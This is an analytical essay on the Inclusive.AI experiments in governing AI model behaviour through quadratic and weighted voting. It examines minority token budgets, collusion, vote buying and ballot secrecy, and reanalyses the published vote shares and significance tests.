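The main objection is that organizers need to know who is affected, and roughly how much, before they can set the budgets, but tokens were supposed to reveal how much people cared. The organizers could make a reasonable guess about how much face descriptions affect blind users. But the strangers in the photographs also have a claim to extra tokens, and the organizers have no practical way to find them all and invite them to vote.

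Organizers would also have to check who qualifies. Asking for medical proof of blindness would intrude on people's privacy and exclude anyone without the paperwork, while taking people at their word would invite false claims. Members of a group also aren't all equally affected, yet a blind person who never uses the app would get the same extra tokens as one who uses it every day.

Other voters may see special budgets as unfair. *Storable Votes* presents saving votes as a way to let a minority win occasionally while treating every voter equally. One Inclusive.AI participant praised the quadratic vote in similar terms: "It treated everyone equally and no one had special influence." Participants generally rated the equal budget higher than the 20/80 budget, but the early adopters in the experiment had no greater stake in the decision than anyone else. People might accept unequal budgets more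 readily if there were a good reason for them.

The *Crypto x AI* survey leaves open how to divide power among users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors and affected communities. Giving a group extra tokens seems easiest to defend on a ballot with several questions, where organizers could restrict the tokens to questions that affect the group and announce the amounts before anyone votes. On a single question like the one about faces, guaranteeing blind users the outcome they want would be more honest than raising their budget until they win.

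## Limiting collusion and vote trading

A quadratic vote measures how strongly people feel only if each person decides independently how to divide their tokens. Voters who collude by coordinating, trading or selling votes can cast more votes with the same tokens. Collusion can hurt a minority, because a majority that would narrowly lose needs very little coordination to win. It can also help minorities, because small groups can trade votes to win questions they would lose alone.

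### Why trading pays

Suppose two voters each have 100 tokens to spend on a ballot with several yes-or-no questions about image descriptions. One cares only about face descriptions and the other only about captions. Under quadratic voting, each can cast √100 = 10 votes on their own question. If they instead split their tokens evenly between the two questions, each casts √50 ≈ 7.07 votes on both, so each question gets 14.1 votes instead of 10 without either voter spending more tokens.

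They gain because the tenth vote on a question takes 19 tokens, while the first takes only one. Each voter gives up some expensive votes on their own question and gets cheap ones from the other in return. If n people with n different concerns all divide their tokens equally, each question gets

n × √(100/n) = 10√n votes,

which is √n times what one person could cast alone. With four partners, each question gets 20 votes. With 25, it gets 50, as many as five people could cast if they cared about nothing else.

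Weighted voting offers no such gain. Each question would get n × 100/n = 100 votes, the same as without the trade.

The economist Robin Hanson considered a similar system, in which everyone gets the same number of points to spend across many elections. In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, he writes that collusion is his biggest worry about it. Georgescu and colleagues also call collusion the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting, and show that people can benefit from swapping a single vote. If the two voters above do this, each casts nine votes on their own question and one on the other's. Both questions still get ten votes, but each voter uses 81 + 1 = 82 tokens instead of 100 and has 18 left.

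Even opponents can save tokens by agreeing to cast fewer votes. Suppose one person plans to cast seven votes for a proposal and another plans to cast nine against it. They can agree that the supporter will cast none and the opponent two. The proposal is still two votes behind, but the supporter has saved 49 tokens and the opponent 77. A minority that expects to lose a question could save some of its tokens this way.

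Inclusive.AI gave each group only one question, so participants could not trade votes across questions. Two people who wanted different changes to the model could still have agreed to split their tokens between the two changes, to keep both ahead of the option to change nothing. None of the experiments tested whether people would collude.

### Several accounts for one person

Under quadratic voting, weighted voting or one-person-one-vote, someone who secretly opens ten accounts with 100 tokens each gets ten times the influence of an honest voter.

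Quadratic voting has another weakness if people can move tokens between accounts. A person with 400 tokens in one account can cast 20 votes for an option. If the same person spreads them evenly over four accounts, each can cast 10 votes, for a total of 40. This is the same √n gain that colluding voters get, but one person controls every account, so nobody can break the agreement. Weighted voting gives that person 400 votes either way.

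### How easily a majority can take back a question

In the earlier six-question example, three minority voters won the one question they cared about by 30 votes to 28.6 against seven majority voters, who had each spread 100 tokens evenly over the ballot.

If each of the seven majority voters moves 1.8 more tokens to that question, together they have 30.08 votes and win. Their total on each of the other five questions falls from 28.6 votes to 28.3. The other three voters cannot respond because they have already spent all their tokens. A single majority voter could also secure the win by moving 14 tokens.

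On the same ballot under weighted voting, the three would lead by 300 votes to 117, and each of the seven would have to move more than 26 tokens. A larger ballot also makes the minority safer under quadratic voting, because with ten questions each majority voter would have to move more than eight tokens.

The majority can coordinate its votes with little secret planning, because its members already want the same outcome and someone only has to tell them that the question is close. In a real vote on a platform like Inclusive.AI, where people talk in a group before voting, this could happen openly.

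### Alliances between minorities

Small groups can use the same arithmetic to win by trading votes. Suppose three more people join the vote, and they care only about a different question, on which the seven also oppose them. The seven again divide their tokens equally, now across three questions, which gives them 40.4 votes on each. Each minority would lose on its own with 30 votes. But if all six minority voters put 50 tokens on each of their two questions, they get 42.4 votes on each and win both.

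If n groups of equal size trade in this way, each needs only about 1/n as many questions on the ballot to beat the majority. The ten blind voters in the Be My Eyes example needed 82 questions to beat 90 sighted voters who cared equally about every question. If they traded votes with three other groups of ten, and the same 90 people opposed all four groups, they would need 21.

Vote trading most helps people who care about one question far more than the others. Someone who cares equally about six questions already spreads their 100 tokens across them and casts 24.5 votes in total, while someone who puts all 100 on one question casts ten. By trading, the second person can spread their tokens too and get help with their own question in return.

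Some people see trading as an advantage of quadratic voting. One commenter in *Quadratic Voting and Collusion*, an online forum discussion, argues that trading is ordinary cooperation, in which people help one another get what they want. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) compares collusion in politics to forming a party and concludes that collusion seems impossible to avoid in voting.

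Cooperation is a good word for an open alliance between, say, blind users who need descriptions of faces and deaf users who need captions. But the gain from trading votes depends on how many partners people find, not on how much they have at stake. Twenty-five people with minor complaints get the same fivefold gain as 25 people who each stand to lose something vital. Minorities with few contacts, or with concerns that nobody wants to support publicly, would benefit least.

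### Buying votes

Selling votes is harder to defend than trading them. In their grant report, Sharma and colleagues concede that a black market in votes is "so hard to suppress" under quadratic voting because people have a reason to create one. They add that researchers could prevent trades by using language models to simulate the voters. This might help researchers study a voting rule, but it would not prevent trades among real voters.

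Quadratic voting makes it especially effective to buy a few votes from each of many people. For example, a political campaign that wants a model to describe debates in a way that favors its candidate could pay ten people who don't care about the question to put one token each on its preferred option. Their ten votes would cancel out the ten votes of an opponent who spent all 100 tokens. Each seller would still have 99 tokens, enough for 9.95 votes on another question. Under weighted voting, those ten tokens would cancel only a tenth of the opponent's votes.

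A vote buyer also needs to know that the seller voted as agreed, and Snapshot's public, signed votes can provide proof. Dune, a data service, has a table listing the choice, voting power and time of each Snapshot vote.

Sharma and colleagues point out that DAO voters appear under their blockchain addresses, not their real identities. This does not prevent vote selling, because a seller can prove that an address is theirs by using its key to sign a message for the buyer.

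Receipts also make trades more reliable. Suppose the two voters from the first example agree to split their tokens, but the one who cares about captions secretly puts all 100 on captions. Captions then get 17.1 votes and face descriptions get only 7.1, fewer than they would have without a deal. Each voter does better by cheating, whatever the other does. With receipts, they can check each other's ballots and refuse to trade again with someone who cheated.

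### Keeping ballots secret

Georgescu and colleagues say the main protection against collusion and vote trading is complete secrecy, so that voters can't prove how they voted. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the same point in a passage quoted in *Quadratic voting and collusion*. Hiding votes from the public isn't enough if voters can still reveal their own.

Snapshot's "shielded voting" hides votes until voting closes, then reveals each one with its address, according to The Block's *Snapshot to let DAOs hide votes with threshold encryption*. The majority in the earlier example could not see how close it was to winning while voting was open. But a vote buyer could wait until the votes were revealed before paying.

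Shutter Network's *Permanent Shielded Voting is Coming to Snapshot* announces a stronger version that keeps individual votes private permanently. This version adds up the votes while they are encrypted and uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let people verify a calculation without seeing the private data behind it. Even so, a voter who keeps the random number used to encrypt a ballot may be able to use it as a receipt, showing a buyer what the ballot contains.

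MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, tries to make such receipts worthless. Buterin proposed the idea in 2019. It works as follows:

1. Each voter registers a cryptographic key and uses it to sign their ballot.
2. The voter encrypts the ballot so that only a coordinator can read it.
3. The voter can secretly replace the key at any time. Ballots signed with the old key then no longer count.
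4. The coordinator counts the valid ballots and publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct.

A seller can still show the buyer a ballot, but the buyer can't tell whether the seller had already replaced the key. The seller can take the money and vote as they like, so the buyer has little reason to pay.

MACI's coordinator cannot falsify the count without detection, but can read every ballot and could tell a buyer who voted for what. A person can also sell their whole account before registering a key, so that the buyer controls it from the start. In a group of 20, the totals alone may show a buyer that a seller didn't deliver, for example if the buyer paid for ten votes on an option that received eight.

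Secrecy also conflicts with Inclusive.AI's aim of keeping a record that anyone can inspect, because outsiders would have to check a proof instead of the ballots. Researchers would find it harder to tell whether blind voters got what they wanted, unless the coordinator published separate totals for them. In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues mention "confidential DAOs" that encrypt governance data, but they present these as a way to protect personal information, not to prevent vote buying.

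A secret ballot can't stop friends who trust each other from trading votes, or a majority from agreeing to put two more tokens on a question. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) suggests changing the voters often. People are less likely to keep a bargain if they don't expect to deal with each other again. Sharma and colleagues also raise the idea of rotating panels of randomly chosen voters, to keep any clique from dominating. But rotation would make it harder for small groups to build lasting alliances, and it would prevent people from saving tokens over several votes, which is another way for a minority to win.

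### Checking identities

Secret ballots do not stop one person from voting many times. Inclusive.AI's participants signed in by email, and one person can easily open several accounts. Both the grant report and the 2026 paper list bots and fake accounts as a limitation. Sharma and colleagues suggest checking physical ID or biometrics, such as a fingerprint or face scan, but leave this to future work. The grant report also suggests reputation scores.

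*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), by Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, considers the same problem in quadratic funding. They write that one person posing as many is simpler than collusion but more devastating, and they see effective identity checks as the clearest solution. They also recommend auditing small groups that receive unusually large sums, and setting penalties for fraud much higher than the amounts involved, because some people will escape detection.

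Identity checks could exclude some of the people Inclusive.AI is meant to include. People without official documents could not take part, and a blind person may have trouble positioning a camera for a face scan. Some participants may also have good reasons to stay anonymous. In the image-bias experiment, almost 16% declined to state a party affiliation. Most of them came from the Global South, and the researchers note that revealing political ties there can be risky. An organizer could separate the identity check from the ballot, but people would still have to trust whoever held the list of voters.

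People can still trade or sell their votes even when a perfect identity check confirms that each account belongs to a different person. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl consider collusion a harder problem than verifying identity, partly because measures against it can also discourage people from building communities.

### Giving connected voters less weight

"Plural" quadratic voting tries to limit collusion by changing how votes are counted. According to Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI* (2023), the Inclusive.AI team successfully applied in November 2023 for a grant to test this rule. The debate study, which appeared in October 2024, compared only ordinary quadratic voting and weighted voting.

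*Plurality* explains that the square root is the ideal rule only if voters do not coordinate. It proposes "correlation discounting", which reduces the combined influence of people with social ties. The strongest version would treat a connected group as a single voter, adding up its members' tokens before taking the square root.

Adding the partners' tokens together before taking the square root would exactly cancel the gain from trading. If two partners each put 50 tokens on a question, the question would get √(50 + 50) = 10 votes instead of √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. The same is true for any number of partners, as long as the system can identify them as connected.

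But it could also remove much of a minority's legitimate influence. The ten blind voters in the Be My Eyes example might belong to the same organizations and use the same app. If the system treated them as one group, their 1,000 tokens would give them 31.6 votes instead of 100. If it found no ties among the 90 sighted voters, they would keep all 900 votes, and their lead would grow from 9:1 to about 28:1.

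If the system also treated the sighted voters as one group, they would have only 94.9 votes, and their lead would shrink to 3 to 1. The choice of which ties to count could therefore affect the result more than anything the voters do. It would probably be easier to identify members of a blind people's association than to work out what 90 sighted strangers have in common.

The discount rewards a minority for winning support from outsiders. One more blind voter would add only 1.5 votes to the group's total, while a sighted supporter with no ties to the group would add ten. For a small group that needs allies anyway, this is an advantage over ordinary quadratic voting.

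*Plurality* acknowledges that the system would need information about people's social ties. Voters would have to reveal their friendships, memberships and perhaps disabilities, but would have a reason to hide them. The system might also find no connection between strangers who arranged a vote trade online.

### Weyl's defense of quadratic voting

Weyl (2015) argues in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* that collusion is unlikely to do serious harm in a large electorate. He considers voters who pay for their votes with money. Without collusion, each person buys votes only for their own benefit. Members of a colluding group also consider the benefit to the other members, so a group of M people buys M times as many votes as they would separately.

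Weyl estimates that under quadratic voting, in an electorate the size of California's, three to seven people with extreme views could do real damage if nobody expected them to collude, and could probably avoid detection. He then considers two things that might stop them.

One obstacle to collusion is the temptation to back out and let the others pay. In some cases this is strong enough to break up the group. In others, a member may still want to contribute because the rest have already bought most of the votes the group needs. Weyl estimates that the group would then need almost 100 people for no one to gain by leaving the agreement.

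The public's reaction also limits collusion. If people suspect a plot, they expect a closer result and buy more votes, which makes it more expensive for the plotters to win. Weyl uses Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, as an example. He measures the harm from bad decisions on a scale from 0% to 100%, where 100% means that every decision goes the wrong way. Collusion among the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage would raise the harm from 0.058% to about 0.5%. It would take roughly 1,000 of them to make a large difference.

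The same reasoning applies to fake identities. One person posing as one or two dozen people might do some damage if nobody expected it, but would need hundreds of thousands of identities if others did. Weyl concludes that quadratic voting is about as resistant to collusion as ordinary markets. He relies on approximations rather than full proofs, and says he is at least 90% confident in some of his results and about 75% in others.

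Only part of this defense applies to a vote like Inclusive.AI's. A fixed budget prevents the kind of collusion Weyl studies, because group members cannot buy extra votes for one another's benefit. But voters can still trade votes across questions without spending money. The temptation to cheat still makes these trades less reliable, as long as nobody can check the ballots.

Weyl's estimates also assume a very large electorate, while Inclusive.AI's groups had between 18 and 30 people. Three to seven colluders would make up between 10% and 39% of such a group. Other voters would also react less strongly to suspected collusion, because their token budgets are fixed. To cast more votes on one question, they would have to take tokens from other questions, which is impossible on a single-question ballot.

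## Reading the voting results

Inclusive.AI held 12 votes, four in each of the two rounds of the image-bias experiment and four in the debate study. Changing the voting rule or the token budget rarely changed which option got the largest average share of tokens. People from the Global South favored tracking user preferences in all four of their votes, and participants in the debate study favored more specific facts in all four of theirs. Among blind users, adding tags led in three votes and tracking preferences led in one.

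These averages describe how people divided their tokens, not necessarily which option won. The researchers' statistical tests also compare ballots rather than winners. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a counting rule's effects than some of the published claims suggest.

### Token shares in the 12 votes

The table shows the average percentage of their tokens that people put on each option, with the leading option in bold. Where the two ballots had different options, the column heading lists the image-bias option before the debate option. "Weighted" is the rule labeled "ranked" in the researchers' tables.

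| Condition | People | Keep current model | Additional user information / more specific facts | Track preferences / feedback loop | Tags / analyze emotions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global South round** | | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal budget | 26 | 16.3% | 16.0% | **32.2%** | 25.8% | 90.2% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 budget | 24 | 9.0% | 14.9% | **33.6%** | 26.5% | 84.0% |
| Weighted, equal budget | 27 | 14.8% | 25.5% | **32.0%** | 21.0% | 93.3% |
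| Weighted, 20/80 budget | 25 | 11.3% | 28.0% | **30.1%** | 23.4% | 92.8% |
| **Blind users round** | | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal budget | 20 | 12.1% | 21.0% | 28.2% | **33.2%** | 94.5% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 budget | 19 | 10.8% | 21.0% | 32.1% | **34.4%** | 98.3% |
| Weighted, equal budget | 18 | 5.3% | 17.7% | 36.3% | **40.7%** | 100.0% |
| Weighted, 20/80 budget | 18 | 10.7% | 27.8% | **38.1%** | 22.3% | 98.9% |
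| **Debate study** | | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal budget | 29 | 8.1% | **43.0%** | 15.2% | 26.0% | 92.4% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 budget | 30 | 11.9% | **32.7%** | 21.9% | 30.8% | 97.3% |
| Weighted, equal budget | 27 | 11.9% | **39.4%** | 19.0% | 29.3% | 99.6% |
| Weighted, 20/80 budget | 28 | 14.0% | **40.4%** | 18.8% | 24.2% | 97.3% |

The clearest result is that few people wanted to leave the models unchanged. Keeping the current model came last in 11 of the 12 votes and next to last in the other. It never got more than about 16%, while an even split would have given it 25%.

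Support for the leading options was much less decisive. None received half of the tokens, and some barely led. In the debate study's quadratic vote with a 20/80 budget, the option for more specific facts beat the option for analyzing emotions by two percentage points, but in a group of 30, each of those averages has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Similar options may also have split the vote. In every condition, blind participants gave more tokens to the two personalization options combined (additional user information and preference tracking) than to tags. The combined share ranged from 49% to 66%. Tags' lead in three votes therefore doesn't show that blind users preferred tags to personalization.

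### Why average shares are not vote counts

An average gives every participant the same weight, whatever their budget, and takes no square roots. It therefore matches the official count only under weighted voting with an equal budget, which was used in three of the 12 votes. For the other nine, it shows what the result would have been if the organizers had averaged the ballots.

In the 20/80 conditions, the early adopters' preferences could have made the official winner different from the option that leads the published averages. The weighted 20/80 vote among blind users had 18 participants, and about four of them held 80% of the tokens. If those four put 40% of their tokens on tags and 20% on preference tracking, the other 14 would have to average 17% on tags and 43% on tracking to produce the published averages of 22% and 38%. Tags would then win the official count with about 35% of all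 tokens to tracking's 25%.

The same problem affects a claim in the debate study. Sharma and colleagues write that early adopters influenced the outcome of the 20/80 votes by narrowing the gap between the feedback loop and emotion analysis. The gap did shrink, from 10.7 points to 8.9 under quadratic voting and from 10.3 to 5.4 under weighted voting. But early adopters count no more than anyone else in these averages, so their extra tokens cannot have caused the change.

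Square roots can also change the winner. The following invented ballots would give nearly the same averages and standard deviations for tags and tracking as the blind users' quadratic vote with an equal budget:

- Fifteen of the 20 voters put 44 of their 100 tokens on tags, and the other five put none.
- One of those five puts all 100 tokens on tracking. Everyone else puts 24 on it.
- Everyone splits any remaining tokens evenly between the other two options.

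Tags lead by 660 tokens to 556, or 33% to 28%. But under quadratic voting, tags get 15 × √44 = 99.5 votes, and tracking gets √100 + 19 × √24 = 103.1. Tracking wins because its tokens come from more voters, even though 15 of the 20 voters like tags best. The real ballots may have been very different, but the published averages are consistent with this example.

### Did different configurations produce different winners?

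In the summary of their grant report, Sharma and colleagues write that different voting configurations "led to different winning outcomes". The averages give little support for this. The same option leads all four votes in the Global South round, and only the weighted 20/80 vote has a different leading option in the blind users round.

The report presents the official results in a chart, but its discussion of the voting outcomes does not name the winners. The claim may be correct, since official counts can differ from average shares. But different winners would not prove that the configuration caused the difference, because each condition had different voters, and chance differences between such small groups could easily change a close result.

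The configurations seem to have had more effect on second place. In the Global South round, tags came second in both quadratic votes, while additional user information came second in both weighted votes. This could matter to a developer planning to adopt two changes.

OpenAI did not repeat the claim about different winners in its review of the grants, which covered only how participants perceived the voting methods.

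### Testing whether people voted differently

For the image-bias experiment, the researchers used multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) to test whether the groups' average ballots differed by more than the usual variation between people would explain. MANOVA compares groups on several measurements at once, which here were the shares each person gave to the four options.

The result comes with a P-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the voting rule or budget had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the P-value is below 0.05. These are the P-values that Sharma and colleagues report in the 2026 paper:

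| Test | Global South round | Blind users round |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rule, tested alone | 0.022 | 0.371 |
| Budget, tested alone | 0.633 | 0.403 |
| Voting rule, with an interaction included | 0.107 | 0.392 |
| Budget, with an interaction included | 0.924 | 0.081 |
| Interaction between rule and budget | 0.929 | 0.216 |

The voting rule made a significant difference in the Global South round when tested alone. Most of the difference came from the additional user information option, to which participants gave an average of 15% of their tokens under quadratic voting and 27% under weighted voting.

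The researchers measured the difference with a statistic called Pillai's trace. With two groups, it is the proportion of the variation between people that group membership accounts for, measured on the combination of the four shares that best separates the groups. In the Global South round, the voting rule accounted for 11%, while chance alone would produce about 4% on average in a group of that size. Among blind users, it accounted for 5.8%, compared with about 5.4% from chance.

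The round with blind users had only 75 people, so it could have missed a real effect. With that sample size, an effect as large as the one in the Global South round would have given a P-value of about 0.08. But the pattern did not repeat, since blind users gave the "additional user information" option only two points less under quadratic voting.

The Global South result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested two factors in each of two rounds, making four tests. If neither factor had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 9% chance of getting at least one P-value of 0.022 or lower.

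### What happens when the tests include an interaction

Adding an interaction, which allows the effect of the voting rule to depend on the budget, raised the P-value for the voting rule in the Global South round from 0.022 to 0.107. In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the effect might become significant with a larger sample.

The change probably has a simpler explanation. The researchers coded the equal budget as 1 and the 20/80 budget as 0. With that coding, a standard analysis that includes an interaction tests the effect of the voting rule only among people with the 20/80 budget, about half of the sample. The interaction had a P-value of 0.929, so there is no sign that the effect of the rule depended on the budget. The test without the interaction is therefore the better guide, and it still provides modest evidence that the rule affected how people voted.

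Among blind users, the budget's effect had a P-value of 0.081 when the analysis included an interaction between budget and voting method. Sharma and colleagues call this significant, although it misses the usual threshold. For the same reason as before, this test most likely compares the two budgets only under weighted voting. Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the budget mattered more under weighted than quadratic voting, but the interaction, which tests this, had a P-value of 0.216.

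The one striking difference in the averages came under weighted voting, where blind users gave tags 40.7% of their tokens with an equal budget but only 22.3% with a 20/80 budget. A separate test of this difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, gives a P-value of about 0.008. However, this is the largest of eight such differences in that round (four options under two voting rules), and correcting for that raises the P-value to about 0.06. The difference may be real, but it would need to appear again in a new group of voters to be convincing.

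### The debate study

In the debate study, Sharma and colleagues write that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but they report no test of whether token shares differed between voting rules. They report significant effects of voting rules only on how participants rated the process.

Averaged over both budgets, each option's share differed by at most three percentage points between quadratic and weighted voting. The option for more specific facts, for example, got 38% under quadratic voting and 40% under weighted voting.

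People also don't seem to have spread their tokens more widely under quadratic voting, though they should have had a reason to, because each further vote for an option takes more tokens than the last. One measure of this is the chance that two tokens picked at random from a person's ballot, with the first put back before the second is picked, support the same option. That chance is 25% if the person divides their tokens evenly and 100% if they put them all on one option. The published averages and standard deviations imply about 51% and 46% in the two quadratic conditions, and 43% and 42% in the two weighted conditions. If anything, people concentrated their tokens slightly more under quadratic voting, although the difference could be due to chance.

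### The missing tokens

The average shares in each vote should add up to 100%, because every token a person allocates goes to one of the four options, but they do so in only one of the 12 votes. The gaps are largest in the Global South round, where the shares in the quadratic vote with a 20/80 budget total just 84%, and rounding cannot explain gaps of this size.

The researchers may have entered zeros for participants who never voted, but that cannot fully explain the shortfall. In a group of 30, one missing voter would lower the total by 3.3 points, and the debate study's quadratic 20/80 vote is only 2.7 points short. Unspent tokens are not an obvious explanation either, since weighted voting divides all of a person's voting power among the options they choose. Sharma and colleagues do not explain the shortfall.

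In six of the 12 votes, including all four in the Global South round, the missing share is larger than the leading option's margin, so the runner-up would move ahead if all the missing tokens belonged to it. That is unlikely to have happened in every vote. Preference tracking led so consistently in the Global South round that it was probably the most popular option there, but the exact margins are unreliable.

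The gaps also weaken the one significant result for the voting rule. In the Global South round, additional user information got 11.2 points less under quadratic voting than under weighted voting. The other three options together gained only 5.4 points. The remaining 5.8 points, about half of the drop, are missing from the totals.

MANOVA may have detected this difference in missing tokens. If every ballot added up to 100%, any three shares would determine the fourth, so the test could use only three. The researchers' tests used all four, which makes them sensitive to differences in how much is missing as well as in what people preferred.

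### Recounting the same ballots

A voting rule can affect the result by leading people to fill in their ballots differently or by counting the same ballots differently. MANOVA tests only for the first effect. The researchers could have measured the second by counting each set of ballots under both rules.

Two conditions have an equal budget, one quadratic and one weighted. Counting both sets of ballots with both formulas gives four results. If the quadratic ballots elect tags and the weighted ballots elect tracking under either formula, the formula doesn't affect the winner, and the two groups must have voted differently. If both sets elect tags with the square root and tracking without it, the formula alone changes the winner.

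The recount needs only each person's budget and how they divided it. The researchers could also recount the 20/80 ballots as if everyone had the same number of tokens, which would show how often the early adopters' extra tokens changed the winner.

Researchers have already used recounts to study votes on public budgets. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) reports that the method of equal shares funded 17 projects in the Aarau vote, ten more than funding the most popular projects first would have. Both results come from the same ballots, so differences between voters cannot explain the ten extra projects.

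*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) makes a similar comparison for 35 budget votes held between 2019 and 2022. The method of equal shares somewhat raised satisfaction among the least satisfied voters but lowered it among the more satisfied majority, and average satisfaction fell. This is much closer to the evidence Inclusive.AI needed, because it shows who gains and who loses when the counting rule changes. However, the minority in Amsterdam were the voters who did worst in the vote, and they may not have been the people the decisions affected most.

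A recount has its own weakness, because people might have voted differently if they had known about the other rule. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) varied how people marked their ballots and compared ways of counting them, using an experiment with 1,800 participants and four budget elections. When they funded the most popular projects first, the results depended heavily on the ballot format and on how many people took part, but the results barely changed with the method of equal shares.

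Inclusive.AI's experiments already use the random assignment needed to study how people respond to a voting rule. Recounting the same ballots without quadratic voting's square root would show whether the square root itself ever changed a winner.

### The comparison with one-person-one-vote

In both the 2026 paper and the debate study, the researchers claim that quadratic voting gave marginalized voices significantly more impact than one-person-one-vote. Neither experiment included one-person-one-vote, and neither paper reports a test of the claim.

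It is also unclear whose impact the researchers mean. Blind people would have decided the blind users' round under any voting rule, and the debate study did not select participants for belonging to a marginalized group.

In the debate study, Republicans, a political minority, were less likely than Democrats to support more specific facts (P = 0.084) and more likely to support the feedback loop (P = 0.054), though neither difference meets the usual threshold for significance. The feedback loop ranked third by average share in all four conditions, with about 19% under both voting rules. There is no sign that quadratic voting helped this option, which Republicans were more likely to support.

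The researchers could use the ballots they already have to roughly compare quadratic voting with single-choice voting. They could count the option to which each person gave the most tokens as that person's single vote, splitting it equally if there was a tie. They could then compare the winners under the two methods and check which groups preferred each one.

This would still be only an approximation, because some people with just one vote might abandon a favorite that seemed unlikely to win. The reason the winner changed would also matter. In the invented ballots above, tags would win under one-person-one-vote with 15 of the 20 votes, but tracking wins under quadratic voting. Only one voter puts tracking first, and modest support from the others helps it win. The winner therefore changes because tracking is a widely acceptable second choice, not because a minority feels strongly about it.

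## Measuring whether participants found the vote fair

Inclusive.AI's main finding is about how fair and democratic the votes felt, so it depends on a survey of participants. The survey supports equal budgets more strongly than it supports quadratic voting. In the image-bias experiment, participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than weighted voting but rated it lower on several other aspects of democracy. The debate study found the opposite on one of these aspects, liberal democracy.

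### The survey questions

Participants rated most statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues list 13 statements about the process, the voting rule and the budget. One was "I found the voting method fair". Two others were about whether participants had equitable shares of the voting power, and whether the way it was divided could lead to a surprising result.

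The team took ten more ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in which experts score how democratic countries are. V-Dem distinguishes several ideas of democracy. Electoral democracy means choosing leaders in free elections, participatory democracy means citizens taking an active part, and deliberative democracy means reaching decisions through reasoned discussion. Liberal democracy means protecting individuals and minorities from both the state and the majority. Political equality means different social groups have similar political power.

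Of these ratings, liberal democracy comes closest to measuring whether a vote protects minorities. Others, such as "judicial constraints on the executive" (whether courts can hold a government to the law), are a poor fit for an hour-long online vote like Inclusive.AI's.

### Ratings in the image-bias experiment

Participants liked the process whichever voting rule they used. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it an average of 6.23 for being enjoyable or meaningful and 5.80 for how much they would trust it to reflect public consensus on stereotypes. On the five-point scale, they rated their voting method 4.14 for being a meaningful way to include their voice.

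These high scores say little about the voting rules. The researchers had recruited people through their own contacts and paid them, which may have made everyone more generous. That would raise the ratings in all four conditions, so the differences between conditions are more informative. Sharma and colleagues report these differences in the 2026 paper, in points on the five-point scale:

| Rating | Difference | P-value |
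|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic compared with weighted voting** | | |
| Fairness of the voting method | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Political equality | +0.26 | 0.058 |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 | 0.059 |
| Participatory democracy | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | −0.21 | 0.081 |
| **Equal compared with 20/80 budget** | | |
| Electoral democracy | +0.28 | 0.001 |
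| Expecting unexpected outcomes | −0.97 | below 0.001 |
| **Interaction between quadratic voting and an equal budget** | | |
| Voting method meaningful for including my voice | +0.62 | 0.003 |
| Deliberative democracy | +0.60 | 0.033 |

The largest difference, almost a full point, was in whether people thought the distribution of voting power could lead to an unexpected outcome. People with equal budgets were much less likely to think so. This makes sense, since under the 20/80 budget a few people held most of the tokens. But an unexpected outcome isn't necessarily unfair. Most people would be surprised if the ten blind voters in the Be My Eyes example beat the 90 sighted ones, but that could still be a fair result.

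The +0.62 for having a voice is an interaction, the difference between the effect of quadratic voting with an equal budget and its effect with a 20/80 budget. Quadratic voting could, for instance, have raised the rating by 0.31 points with an equal budget and lowered it by 0.31 with a 20/80 budget. The figure does not mean that people with quadratic voting and an equal budget scored 0.62 points above everyone else.

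The researchers combined the fairness results from the Global South and blind user rounds. They do not report separately whether blind participants found quadratic voting fairer, although blind people's experience was one of the main reasons for the project.

### Ratings in the debate study

*From Experts to the Public* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the debate study, reports that quadratic voting raised ratings of liberal democracy by 0.25 points (P = 0.036) and of political equality by 0.49 points (P = 0.037). An equal budget raised ratings of political equality by 0.81 points (P < 0.001). The published version repeats the claim about liberal democracy but leaves out the figures.

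The published version also gives average scores for the four conditions as a sign of general satisfaction. Quadratic voting with a 20/80 budget scored highest, at 4.17, followed by weighted voting with an equal budget (3.96), weighted voting with a 20/80 budget (3.93) and quadratic voting with an equal budget (3.89). This would be awkward for the team's conclusion, since they recommend the combination that scored lowest.

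However, the longer version reports the same four numbers as answers to a narrower question about how well the process maintained order, so they are probably not overall ratings. The differences are also small for groups of 27 to 30 people. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about one point, as they did for this question in the image-bias experiment's equal-budget conditions, the 0.28 gap between the highest and lowest scores would have a margin of error of about 0.5.

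The +0.39 from the image-bias experiment is the only direct estimate of how much fairer people found quadratic voting than weighted voting, because the debate study's regression results do not include the effect of quadratic voting on agreement with the statement "I found the voting method fair".

### The conflict over liberal democracy

Quadratic voting lowered the liberal democracy rating by 0.21 points in one experiment and raised it by 0.25 in the other. The average of the two estimates, weighted toward the more precise one, is very close to zero.

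Chance alone does not explain the conflict very well. A rough test of the difference between the two estimates gives a P-value of about 0.005, although this overstates the evidence because the difference was tested only after it stood out. Differences in participants and topics may explain some of the conflict. Blind people and people from the Global South voted on image stereotypes, while a general sample of Americans voted on political video. The Americans may also have been thinking of their own country's elections when they answered questions about democracy.

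The team could also have scored the answers in opposite directions in the two experiments. It would be odd to assume this mistake without other evidence, but several of the published results have a similar problem.

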